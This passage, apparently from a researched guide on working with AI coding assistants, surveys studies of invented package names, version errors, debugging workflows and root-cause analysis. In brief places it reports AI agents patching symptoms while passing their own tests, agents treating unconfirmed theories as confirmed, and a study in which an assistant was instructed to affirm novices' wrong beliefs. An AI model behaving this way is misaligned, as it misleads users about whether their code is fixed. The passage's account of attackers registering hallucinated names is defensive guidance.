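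The two studies counted differently, so comparing their rates does not show whether the best models have improved since GPT-4 Turbo. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov took names only from the answers and removed several kinds of false alarm. Churilov also finds that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, but this rests on a single large open model, DeepSeek V3.2. Small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them small enough to run on a laptop. Looking up relevant text before the model answered cut this to 11.5%.

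Churilov did not test agents, which can look up a package before naming it. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov's rates are far below those of Fan and colleagues, who also counted invented functions and chose obscure questions.

### The names that all five models invented

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models. Just over half of the names differ from a real package's name by one character. Four belong to a section of npm reserved for one organisation, so an outsider could not register them.

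Earlier versions of the paper had a longer list of 127 names and gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov had compared the names with package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and had counted some correct import lines as inventions. For the new version, published in November 2026, he looked up each name on the live registries, using two separate lookup services for each registry, and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as missing only if all four lookups agreed. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the date of the answer, so that names registered afterwards would still count as invented.

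The old total was also a miscount, because the stored data held 139 names. Of the 35 names Churilov removed, 26 came only from correct import lines, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and he could not settle the other three. The overall rates fell by about a fifth. Articles written before the correction, including 張's, still give the old figures.

Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers from using them.

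The list of names that all the models share became public by accident on 30 April 2026, a day after Churilov reported it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. Publication had no visible effect: one of the 104 published names gained a package, as did 24 of the 2,178 others, which is about 1% of each group. But the main comparison involved fewer than 200 names, so it could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

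The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the tests began, which the registries had since removed. It isn't clear that attackers chose these names because of AI, and some may be ordinary typosquats. On this evidence, an invented name usually leads to a failed installation. But an attacker can register such a name for free and needs only one careless installation to succeed, so the attack is still worth guarding against.

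### Names that exist but belong to another package

A package name suggested by an assistant can also exist in a registry but belong to a different package from the one the programmer needs. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a programmer's own computer, with a larger Llama model as a backup. They wrote 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to make the model invent packages. Their software looked up each package name on PyPI and, if the name existed, judged the package by its name and details such as whether it listed a maintainer and linked to GitHub. The software flagged 179 of 823 names as hallucinations, and half of those flagged existed on PyPI.

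Raj and Sahu describe the existing half as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Judging by the list of names, many may instead be correct import names. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, and `import PIL` is the correct way to load the image library Pillow. The names `faiss`, `tabula`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also correct in import lines, although their packages have other names. These five names account for 52 of the 90 flags. The software read import lines as well as install commands, and it translated an import name into a package name only if PyPI had no package under the import name. It could therefore have flagged correct code, much as Churilov's earlier versions did.

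Raj and Sahu did not check each flagged package, and they acknowledge that the maintainer count they relied on is zero for nearly every project. The study is therefore weak evidence that half of the package names a local model invents are traps. It does show how correct code can lead a programmer to install the wrong package. If Python reports that there is no module named `tabula`, a programmer might naturally type `pip install tabula`, which installs a different package from the one the code needs.

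### Real functions and wrong versions

A library may rename a parameter, retire a function or add a new one, so code that is correct for one version can fail with another. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models filled in missing function calls in real programs, named functions from descriptions, and wrote out functions' parameters from memory.

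Every model family did worse on functions that had changed between versions. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 80.2 and 68.9. Telling a model which version the project used made no measurable difference. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues let three of them reason at length, the scores rose but the gap remained.

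When a model chose the wrong function, it often chose a real one from the same library. Some of these choices may have worked, since only the function in the original program counted as right. Parameters were a bigger problem. When the models had to list all of a function's parameters for a given version, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to another version. A further 7% to 42%, depending on the model and library, appeared in no version, although some functions accept parameters that their definitions don't list. The models made fewer such errors in ordinary code, apparently because they left out the parameters they were less sure of.

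Cipollone and colleagues also found that giving the model a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This isn't strong evidence that documentation solves the version problem, because the description also indicated what the missing line was supposed to do. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of documentation more directly in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 270 recent changes to Python libraries. In one, SciPy's maintainers removed its `histogram` function and told users to call NumPy's instead. Some of the changes involved deprecated functions, which still work but which maintainers plan to remove.

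The 11 models in that study were older or smaller, such as GPT-4o mini. When the models had only a short description of the change, 43% of the programs that used the new interface ran successfully, compared with 66% when they had the full documentation. Wrong parameters caused about a quarter of the failures. Asking the models to reason first, or to check their code against the documentation afterwards, added about 11 percentage points. Newer models would presumably score higher, but pasting in the relevant documentation probably still helps.

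Assistants also give version numbers that don't exist. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks, asking for a version number beside each imported library. About 11% of the numbers matched no published release. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, but that package's releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

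The versions that did exist were often old. The typical one came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training cut-off, probably because older releases appear in more of the training text. In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one version had a publicly known security flaw. The share in everyday code is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one flaw on record.

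Looking up the safest version of each library and putting it in the prompt works better than telling the assistant to avoid versions with known flaws. When Wang and colleagues tested both, the instruction hardly helped, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of affected tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Supplying the safest versions instead cut the share to between 11% and 28%. On a second set of tasks, supplying the version also raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that installed and passed a type check from 16% to 90%.

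### What to check, and in what order

The first four checks in the table come before installation, since a malicious package can do damage while it installs. All five are worth doing for an unfamiliar package. For a new function in a library the project already uses, the last three are enough.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the package's page on the registry | A name that nobody has published | A malicious or unrelated package with that name |
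| Look at its age, release history and owner | A package that appeared last week, or one that its owner abandoned years ago | A patient attacker, or a hijacked account. Honest new packages also look suspicious |
| Find the install command, function and parameters in the official documentation | The wrong package, and invented or retired functions | Differences between the documented version and the installed one |
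| Pin an exact version and look it up in a vulnerability database | Invented version numbers, known flaws and unexpected upgrades | Flaws that nobody has reported, and code written for another version |
| Run the compiler or a type checker | Many missing functions and wrong parameters | Faulty logic, and errors in libraries that lack type information |

Pinning a package means recording its exact version so that every later installation uses the same one. In *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of their work, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) recommend also recording a hash, a fingerprint that shows whether the downloaded file has changed. The hash will still match if the file was malicious when the hash was recorded, so they also recommend that a person review every new package.

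Attackers can fake a package's description, documentation and GitHub repository, so it is safer to find the documentation through a source that the package's owner doesn't control, such as a well-known project that uses the package, than through a link on the registry page or in the assistant's answer.

A compiler or type checker looks for names and types that don't fit together without running the program. Wang and colleagues compared one type checker's verdicts with test results for 724 programs by GPT-5.4. About 77% of the programs installed and passed the type check, but only about half of those passed their tests. Of the programs that failed to install or drew a warning, more than a third passed their tests anyway. A warning is a reason to look at the line, and a clean result still leaves the program to test. (Tests can themselves pass on wrong code.)

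Asking the assistant whether a package exists is not an independent check. In the 2024 study, three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were more than 75% accurate at recognising package names they had invented, while the fourth called most names valid. An assistant with web search can do better, but *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes one that searched and still failed on a task where the right function was in PyTorch or SciPy, depending on the PyTorch version.

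### From an install command to a safe decision

Suppose a programmer wants to extract tables from a PDF report. The assistant tells her to run `pip install tabula` and gives her a program that calls `tabula.read_pdf("report.pdf")`.

The name exists, so the installation would succeed. But as Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting*, the `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. Its last release was in November 2012. If she installed it and ran the program, she would get an error because the package has no `read_pdf` function. This error is the built-in check that Willison describes, and here she would lose only a few minutes, but with a malicious package it would come too late to protect her.

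Instead, she opens the registry page first and decides from the description and date not to install the package. The documentation for the PDF tool gives the package name as `tabula-py` and the import line as `import tabula`, so the assistant's program had the right module and only the install command was wrong. She goes back to PyPI, checks that `tabula-py` has a steady release history and belongs to the project whose documentation she read, and looks up its current version in a vulnerability database. If it has no known flaws, she pins that version and installs it in an environment separate from her other projects.

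The documentation also shows that `read_pdf` reads only the first page unless the call includes a `pages` argument, which the assistant's call lacks. The call would run without an error and pass a type checker, but it would skip the last eleven pages of a twelve-page report. She adds `pages="all"` and compares the output with the PDF before using it.

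## Finding the cause of a bug with an assistant

A programmer can look up a package name in a registry to see whether an assistant invented it, but can't look up the cause of a bug in the same way. The root cause is the fault that produces the symptom the programmer sees, and it may be in any file, in the data or in the machine's set-up. Assistants still often find it, and debugging is one of their most common uses. Their success depends a good deal on what the programmer tells them.

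### What programmers tell the assistant

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. The messages come from 11,579 chat sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used SpecStory, which saves each chat as a file in the project folder, and published those files on GitHub with their code. The researchers did not set the tasks or watch the developers work.

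The researchers read samples of messages over four rounds until they had 20 stable categories. GPT-5 mini then labelled every message, with the previous exchange as context, and could give one message several labels. To check the labels, two researchers classified 400 messages by hand. Averaged over the 20 categories, 77% of the model's labels were right, and it gave 85% of the labels it should have. The two researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

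Failure reports made up 24.0% of messages, second only to requests to write or change code (34.5%). The shares below add up to more than 24.0% because some messages belong to more than one category.

| Kind of failure report | Example | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a symptom | "table doesn't update until I refresh" | 14.8% |
| Pastes machine output | An error message or a stack trace | 8.8% |
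| Says that the last fix failed | "still not working" | 3.8% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that developers mostly report what they see and leave the assistant to find the cause. They base this on a close reading of 80 random messages from each of 20 categories, which is enough to show that the habit is common but not to measure how common. The percentages don't measure it either, because none of the categories counts messages in which a developer names a cause.

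The sample leans towards small personal projects. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the typical repository had 15 commits (saved changes) over four active days. The sample includes no private company code, and professional teams may well write fuller bug reports than these users did. Tang and colleagues also left out 1,705 sessions with agents that run in a terminal, mostly Claude Code, because those logs mix the user's messages with output from tools. SpecStory doesn't reliably save screenshots, so a message such as "Nope, still gray." may have come with a picture that explained it.

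### From symptom to "still broken"

A typical debugging session starts with a change that breaks something. The developer describes the symptom, the assistant proposes a fix, the developer reports that the program is still broken, and the assistant guesses again. In Tang and colleagues' data, developers were 2.9 times as likely as usual to complain that a fix had failed right after describing a symptom, and 1.7 times as likely as usual to describe a new symptom right after such a complaint. Of the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, about a fifth were mainly debugging, and in those the share of failure reports rose from 44% to 60% as the session went on.

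When a developer replies only "still broken", the assistant learns that one fix failed but gets nothing to help it choose among the remaining causes. The habit makes sense, at least at first, because the reply takes a second to type and the developer can skip the diagnosis if the next guess is right.

Tang and colleagues worry that if one assistant diagnoses a bug, explains the code and checks the repair, nothing else may verify its work. This is a concern rather than a finding, since the chat logs don't show whether the bugs got fixed. Developers in the study did also ask the assistant to explain how their code behaved and, in 4.0% of messages, to check code or its output. The developer usually still sees whether the symptom has gone, which is a partly independent check.

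An agent's patch can remove a bug's symptom without fixing its cause. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at 12 bugs that had short fixes but that no agent had solved, all from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub bugs. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they patched the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. One bug was in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, where a figure's resolution doubled when a user saved it and loaded it again on some Macs. An agent corrected the scaling in four files that display figures, when the real fix was three lines in the code that saves them. The agents' patches passed the agents' own tests. Because the study picked only unsolved bugs, it doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

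### A debugging procedure

Four steps help keep the assistant's guesses tied to things the programmer has observed:

1. Reproduce the fault, with the shortest sequence of actions that triggers it every time.
2. Give the assistant the exact error, the installed versions, what should have happened, and what changed since the program last worked.
3. Ask for several possible causes, and for what each one predicts.
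4. Make an observation on which the causes disagree, and only then change the code.

Finding a reliable way to trigger the bug may be the most valuable step a programmer can take, because that is where agents fail most often. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested how well 14 agents could find and fix bugs in interactive software. On average, 75.4% of attempts reached the feature that contained the bug, 50.0% saw the faulty behaviour, 43.8% identified the root cause and 41.0% fixed it. A third of the attempts that reached the right feature never triggered the bug, while nearly nine in ten of those that saw it went on to find the cause. However, a language model judged the first three stages, and the bugs that agents triggered may have been the easier ones.

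Bugs often come from a recent change. The version-control program Git can find that change with `git bisect`, which repeatedly tests the version halfway between a good one and a bad one and needs only about ten tests to search 1,000 commits. An assistant can also guess the commit by reading the project's history, but the guess needs checking. *AgentSZZ* (2026) examined 50 cases in which an agent had failed to identify the commit that introduced a bug. In 24 of them, the agent had picked a plausible commit close to the right one, and in 40 it had given its wrong answer with high confidence.

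Builders of coding agents have included the last two steps in their prompts. *CodeScout* (2026) includes a prompt for the model to identify different root causes suggested by the code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes one for the agent to predict which inputs should fail and which should pass before it edits anything, and to revise its theory if the program behaves differently. The prediction has to come first because an assistant can explain almost any result after seeing it.

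### A worked example

Suppose a programmer maintains an online shop written in Python. Since Tuesday's release, customers without a discount have sometimes been getting 20% off. Restarting the server fixes the problem for an hour or two. The release contained two changes: a new cache that keeps customers' price records in memory, and a small cleanup of the code that combines those records with the shop's default settings.

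An engineer suspects that a new cache is causing wrong discounts because they go away after a restart, as they would if the cache were faulty. She tells the assistant that the cache is returning the wrong customer's record and asks for a fix. The assistant replies that two customers probably share a cache key, the label under which the cache stores a record, and supplies code that builds a longer key. This kind of bug is common, but it isn't the cause here. The wrong discounts stop only because she has to restart the server to install the code, and they return an hour later.

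She opens a new conversation and leaves her theory out. She describes the symptom, the effect of restarting and both of Tuesday's changes, and asks for three possible causes and a test to tell them apart. The assistant suggests a test on a copy of the shop on her own machine. With the cache switched off, she should restart the program and send one request at a time, first for customer A, who has a 20% discount, then for customer B, who has none.

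| Possible cause | What B should pay in the test |
|---|---|
| The cache returns another customer's record | Full price, because the cache is off |
| Two simultaneous requests overwrite each other's data | Full price, because only one request runs at a time |
| A's discount stays in memory after A's request | 20% less |

B gets 20% off, which rules out the first two causes at once. If the third is right, B should pay full price when B's request comes first. She restarts the program, reverses the order, and B does. She now has a fault that she can trigger with two requests, and she gives the assistant the code from the tidy-up:

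```python
DEFAULTS = {"currency": "EUR", "discount": 0}

def settings_for(customer):
    settings = DEFAULTS
    settings.update(customer.overrides)
    return settings
```

The line `settings = DEFAULTS` gives the default settings a second name instead of copying them, so the next line writes A's discount into the defaults. Every later customer without a discount setting then gets A's discount until the server restarts. Before Tuesday the line was `settings = DEFAULTS.copy()`. Restoring `.copy()` removes the cause, and the two requests can become a permanent test.

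### When the programmer's theory is wrong

The first assistant in the example never questioned the cache theory. That fits how a model generates text, because when a user blames the cache, a fix to the cache is a likely continuation.

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) tests for this weakness. GPT-4o rewrote exercises from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP+, so that each contained a faulty premise, and human reviewers checked the results. A model that accepts the premise writes code for a problem the user doesn't have. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent just before a risky decision and had another model judge whether its next action fitted what the agent had been able to see. In one of their six settings, the instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and the agent can discover this only by inspecting its environment.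 That setting is closer to debugging, because the evidence against the shop programmer's theory was also available.

Both tests plant the false statement, so neither measures how often a wrong theory spoils ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gives a rough idea from 20,574 real sessions. It found a wrong diagnosis of the project in 11.6% of the episodes in which an agent failed its developer. The most common reason, behind 41% of those wrong diagnoses, was that the agent settled on a plausible explanation and carried on as if it had confirmed it. These figures cover wrong theories from any source. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) observed programmers repairing bugs with AI help and found that wrong early theories from the assistant were the main cause of frustration.

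*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested an extreme case of agreement. Novices had to correct faulty machine-learning code with an assistant instructed to affirm whatever they believed and never hint at a better answer. Unsurprisingly, the assistant misled them. Commercial assistants aren't given such instructions, so the experiment shows how full agreement can mislead programmers rather than what they will normally encounter.

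The simplest precaution is for the programmer to leave their theory out of the first message. If they have already mentioned it, they can ask the assistant to disprove it. *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025) gives models useful rules for this: start from the failed test, take only steps that follow strictly from known facts, and stop on reaching a statement that contradicts the student's belief. In the shop example, B still got the discount with the cache off. A disabled cache can't return a wrong record, so something else must be able to cause the fault.

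### When the facts arrive one at a time

Programmers rarely supply every fact at once. They mention the symptom first, the version number when the first fix fails, and the configuration file two messages later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects models' performance. They split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into small pieces and had a model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average than when given the full instructions at once.

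The table shows the scores for writing a Python function, one of the six kinds of task. The middle column gives the scores for when the model received all the pieces together as a list.

| Model | Full instructions | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
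| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

The middle column shows that rewording the instructions did little harm, so most of the loss comes from the conversation itself. When Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, the models could still do the tasks, but much less consistently. The best runs were only 16% worse than with full instructions, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

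Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to premature answers. A model that lacks a fact tends to assume one and write a complete solution. When the user later supplies the real fact, the model patches that solution instead of starting over. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Describing only a bug's symptoms can lead to the same behaviour, because the assistant bases its first fix on assumptions about the missing facts.

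The study used simulated users and tested models on writing new functions rather than fixing bugs. Unlike a coding agent, the models could not look things up. But Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because real users wander off the subject and sometimes never supply the missing fact.

Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Neither retest covered the strongest models of late 2026.

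Restating the facts helps, especially in a new conversation. Across four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the facts arrived one at a time, 76.6 when the user repeated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when they came together at the start of a new conversation. GPT-4o mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Repeating the facts in the old conversation raised scores only about half as much as starting a new one, presumably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the context and influenced the model.

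Earlier answers can also help, however. Li and colleagues replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling functions with the right arguments, but fell by 13.3 points on coding tasks. A likely reason is that the earlier replies contained code the final answer needed, so it makes sense for a programmer who starts again to bring the working code along.

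### When repairs keep failing

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how much each further repair attempt achieves. They gave 18 models the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval. When a solution failed its tests, the model saw the result and tried again, up to five times. For most models, the benefit of an attempt fell roughly exponentially:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, and λ is the model's rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model with a λ of 0.77, effectiveness halves every 0.9 attempts, so about a fifth of it is left after two attempts.

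Some of this decline is unavoidable. The first repairs fix the easy failures and leave the harder ones for later attempts, so effectiveness would fall even if the model reasoned just as well each time. To account for this, Adnan and Kuhn ran a second experiment in which they kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, leaving only the original problem. They tried an early restart, when the formula predicted a 50% loss of effectiveness, and a late one, when it predicted an 80% loss. In the table, the early restart came after one to three attempts and the late restart after two to five.

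| Model | Effectiveness left after two attempts | Solved without a restart | Early restart | Late restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 14% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 28% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 51% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

With restarting, Llama solved 16 more of the 164 exercises in the same number of attempts, while Devstral and Codestral each solved one fewer. The models whose repairs became less effective fastest gained the most, which supports the idea that their failed attempts were hindering later ones.

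All the models in the table are small enough to run on a good desktop computer. The strongest model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 93.9% of the exercises on the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts, so there was no decline over repeated attempts to measure. HumanEval is too easy to show whether current assistants become less effective as they keep working on hard bugs. The closest evidence is that the failed conversations in Kim and colleagues' study ran longer, which may only mean that hard problems take more turns.

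### When to start again or stop

It is reasonable to start a new conversation after two failed repairs. For most of the models Adnan and Kuhn measured, further attempts had lost well over half their value by then. Newer models probably stay effective for longer, but starting again takes only a few minutes. The first message should contain the steps that reproduce the fault, the exact error, the versions, the current code, and any causes that a test has ruled out. It can leave out the theories the assistant discarded.

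Whether a third conversation is worthwhile after two have failed depends on the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's recent models three times each on 90 faults in running systems. With tools to search the data, GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 32% to 36% of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others, so another try with the same evidence had a fair chance of helping. For the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was only 7% to 8%. When a strong model has failed twice on the same evidence, a third attempt will probably fail too, and the programmer's time is better spent gathering new evidence, for example by adding a log line just before the point of failure.

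If the programmer can't reproduce the fault, and the assistant can't suggest a way to tell the remaining possible causes apart, more conversation will only produce more guesses. The programmer should then add logging and wait for the fault to recur, or ask a colleague who knows the system.

### Three bugs in a cryptography library

Debugging with an assistant can also go very well. Valsorda's *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* describes how an agent found three bugs in new code for ML-DSA, a digital signature method intended to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda, who maintains cryptography code for the Go programming language, had written the program in four days, and it rejected every valid signature. After searching for half an hour while tired, he gave the problem to Claude Code, running the now superseded Opus 4.1.

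Valsorda gave the agent the test command and the folder. He also told it that the signatures had to be right, because they matched a test vector (a published example with a known correct result), and that one intermediate value differed between signing and checking. The agent found the cause a few minutes later. Checking a signature involves keeping only the leading bits of certain numbers. Valsorda had written one function that both did this and encoded the result, and had used it where the numbers were already shortened, so the program shortened them twice. The agent wrote a small test to confirm its theory, fixed the code and ran the existing tests.

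Valsorda then went back to an earlier version with two bugs that he had already fixed himself. The first was a pair of wrong constants, which had taken him an hour or two to find. The agent found them faster, by printing intermediate values much as he had. It then stopped, although the tests still failed because of the second bug. He started a new session because he assumed the old one's context would do more harm than good. After a couple of false starts, the agent found that one value was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. This bug had been the easier of the two for Valsorda.

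The assistant's diagnoses were better than its repairs. Valsorda called the first repair mediocre and rewrote it, and the last repair corrected a length but not the matching capacity. He didn't mind, because he only wanted to know where the bugs were. Willison, who linked to the report on 1 November 2025, also highlighted this way of working, which doesn't require the programmer to trust the assistant's code.

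The failing tests made this possible. They let the agent reproduce each fault and test its theories, and because they compared the program with published results, they were an independent check on the agent's claims. They also showed that one session had stopped too early. Many bugs in ordinary software have no such test, so it is often worth writing one first.

Three successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and people are more likely to write about a surprising success than a failure. Valsorda discloses that Anthropic had given him a few months of Claude for free, though it did not ask him to write anything. Still, two of the three bugs had known causes, so there is no doubt that the agent diagnosed those two correctly.

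### Faults in running systems

A fault in a production system is harder to diagnose, because the programmer often can't reproduce it at will. Large websites usually consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called services, that send each other requests. When one fails, the services that depend on it fail too, and the first error message may come from a service with no fault of its own. The evidence is the system's telemetry: logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces that show which service called which.

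The best-known test of this task is OpenRCA, in which a model searches tens of gigabytes of telemetry for the root cause of a failure. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models solve well under half of its cases, and that a large share of the correct answers in the successor test, OpenRCA 2.0, had no proper grounds. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites an analysis of five models on the original test, which found that weak and strong models had the same main kinds of failure and that better prompts alone did not remove them.

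Bi and colleagues report much higher scores. Their 90 cases come from eight public collections, including both versions of OpenRCA. They compared three simple ways of using a model: a single call with prepared evidence, an agent that queries the telemetry in SQL, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which writes its own analysis programs. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

| Model | Single call | SQL agent | Codex |
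|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not tested | 86.7% |

The best method without a language model scored 38.9%, and random guessing scored 5.5%. Longer reasoning raised the agents' scores by only 2 to 4 points, while switching from Luna to Sol raised them by 14 to 18. The cost was low in every case, with Luna and Codex costing less than a cent per fault. Sol with SQL answered in about 45 seconds.

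Better models probably explain only part of why these scores are so much higher than OpenRCA's. Bi and colleagues removed cases with several simultaneous faults, missing data or no visible evidence. They also told the model when the fault occurred and which components it could choose from, help that an on-call engineer does not get. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that public collections of this sort are too simple and may make the methods tested on them look better than they are. However, the scores may understate what the strongest models can do, because Bi and colleagues could not afford to test some of them, such as Anthropic's Fable and Opus.

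They also ran five agents from earlier research, whose designers had fixed much of the investigation in advance. With three mid-priced models, these agents averaged 16% to 53%, below all three simple methods. A fixed procedure can miss the cause of a bug. In one case, an online shop's shopping-cart service began to report errors, and two of the earlier agents blamed it. One had followed a procedure that did not include reading logs, and the other had examined only services that were still receiving requests. The fault was in the inventory service, which produced no errors because no requests were reaching it.

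All three simple methods identified inventory as the source of the fault, even with the weakest model in the table. The cart service's log recorded 609 refused connections to inventory, up from 43 before the fault, and the SQL agent confirmed that inventory's requests had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none. Naming inventory was enough for full marks, but an engineer would still have had to find out that the connections failed because inventory's network address no longer pointed to any running copy of the program.

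## Using an assistant on hard problems

Each bug in the previous section had a symptom, so the programmer could see whether a fix had worked. There is often no such sign with hard problems, meaning those that an experienced engineer would not expect to solve quickly. Examples are finding a security flaw in code that seems to work and translating half a million lines into another language. Assistants now solve some of these problems, but they also propose many wrong solutions, so somebody has to check which ones are right.

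### The cost of checking an answer

If a fraction p of an assistant's answers are right and checking each one takes time c, finding a right answer takes c/p on average.

| Share of answers that are right | One-minute check | Ten-minute check | Four-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| 8% | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 50 hours |
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours | 400 hours |

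An assistant that is right one time in a hundred takes less time to use than one that is right half the time, if its answers take a minute to check and the other's take four hours. A program that can check the answers saves most of the human time, so even a very unreliable assistant may be worth running overnight. But a fairly reliable assistant may not be worth asking if only an expert can check its answers.

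People sometimes leave others to check what an assistant produces. For example, someone can generate a bug report in a minute and send it to a project whose maintainers need an afternoon to refute it. The sender then has little reason to care how often the assistant is right.

### One hundred searches for the same flaw

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* gives an unusually full count of one model's hits and misses. In spring 2025 he was studying ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a security flaw in it by hand: the program could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Spotting the flaw requires following about 3,300 lines of code through several functions. Heelan wanted to know whether o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released, would find it too.

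Heelan gave o3 those 3,300 lines and a short description of ksmbd, told it to look for this type of memory error, and asked it to report nothing rather than something false. The model had no tools and could not run the code. He made the same request 100 times, then another 100 times with about 12,000 lines of code.

| Result | 3,300 lines | 12,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the known flaw | 8 | 1 |
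| Runs that reported no bug | 66 | not given |
| False positives | 28 | about 50 per true finding |
| Reports to read per true finding | 4.5 | about 51 |
| Reading time per true finding, at ten minutes a report | 45 minutes | 8.5 hours |

(The first three figures for the shorter code add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or a few runs produced two reports.)

Heelan did not time his reading, so the last row is an estimate based on his remark that he could walk a colleague through the known flaw in ten minutes. Refuting a false report may well take longer, because the reader has to establish that the code is safe.

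The conditions favoured the model, because Heelan knew what type of flaw the code contained and included just enough of the surrounding code to make it visible. An engineer searching unfamiliar code knows none of this. Even so, in two-thirds of the runs the model said the code had no bugs. A single report of no problems from a model like this is therefore very weak evidence that code is sound.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the difference between 8 and 3 successful runs could easily be chance. o3's drop from 8 to 1 when given more code is harder to attribute to chance. It also fits the results above on long conversations, where models did better when given a selection of the relevant text.

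One report from the longer searches described a similar flaw in the same file that Heelan hadn't known about, a more valuable find than the flaw he was looking for. Reading it, he realised that his planned fix for the first flaw was incomplete, because a second connection could still be using the memory. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw had made the same mistake, and others had avoided it. He admits that with so many false positives he might not have read those reports closely enough to notice.

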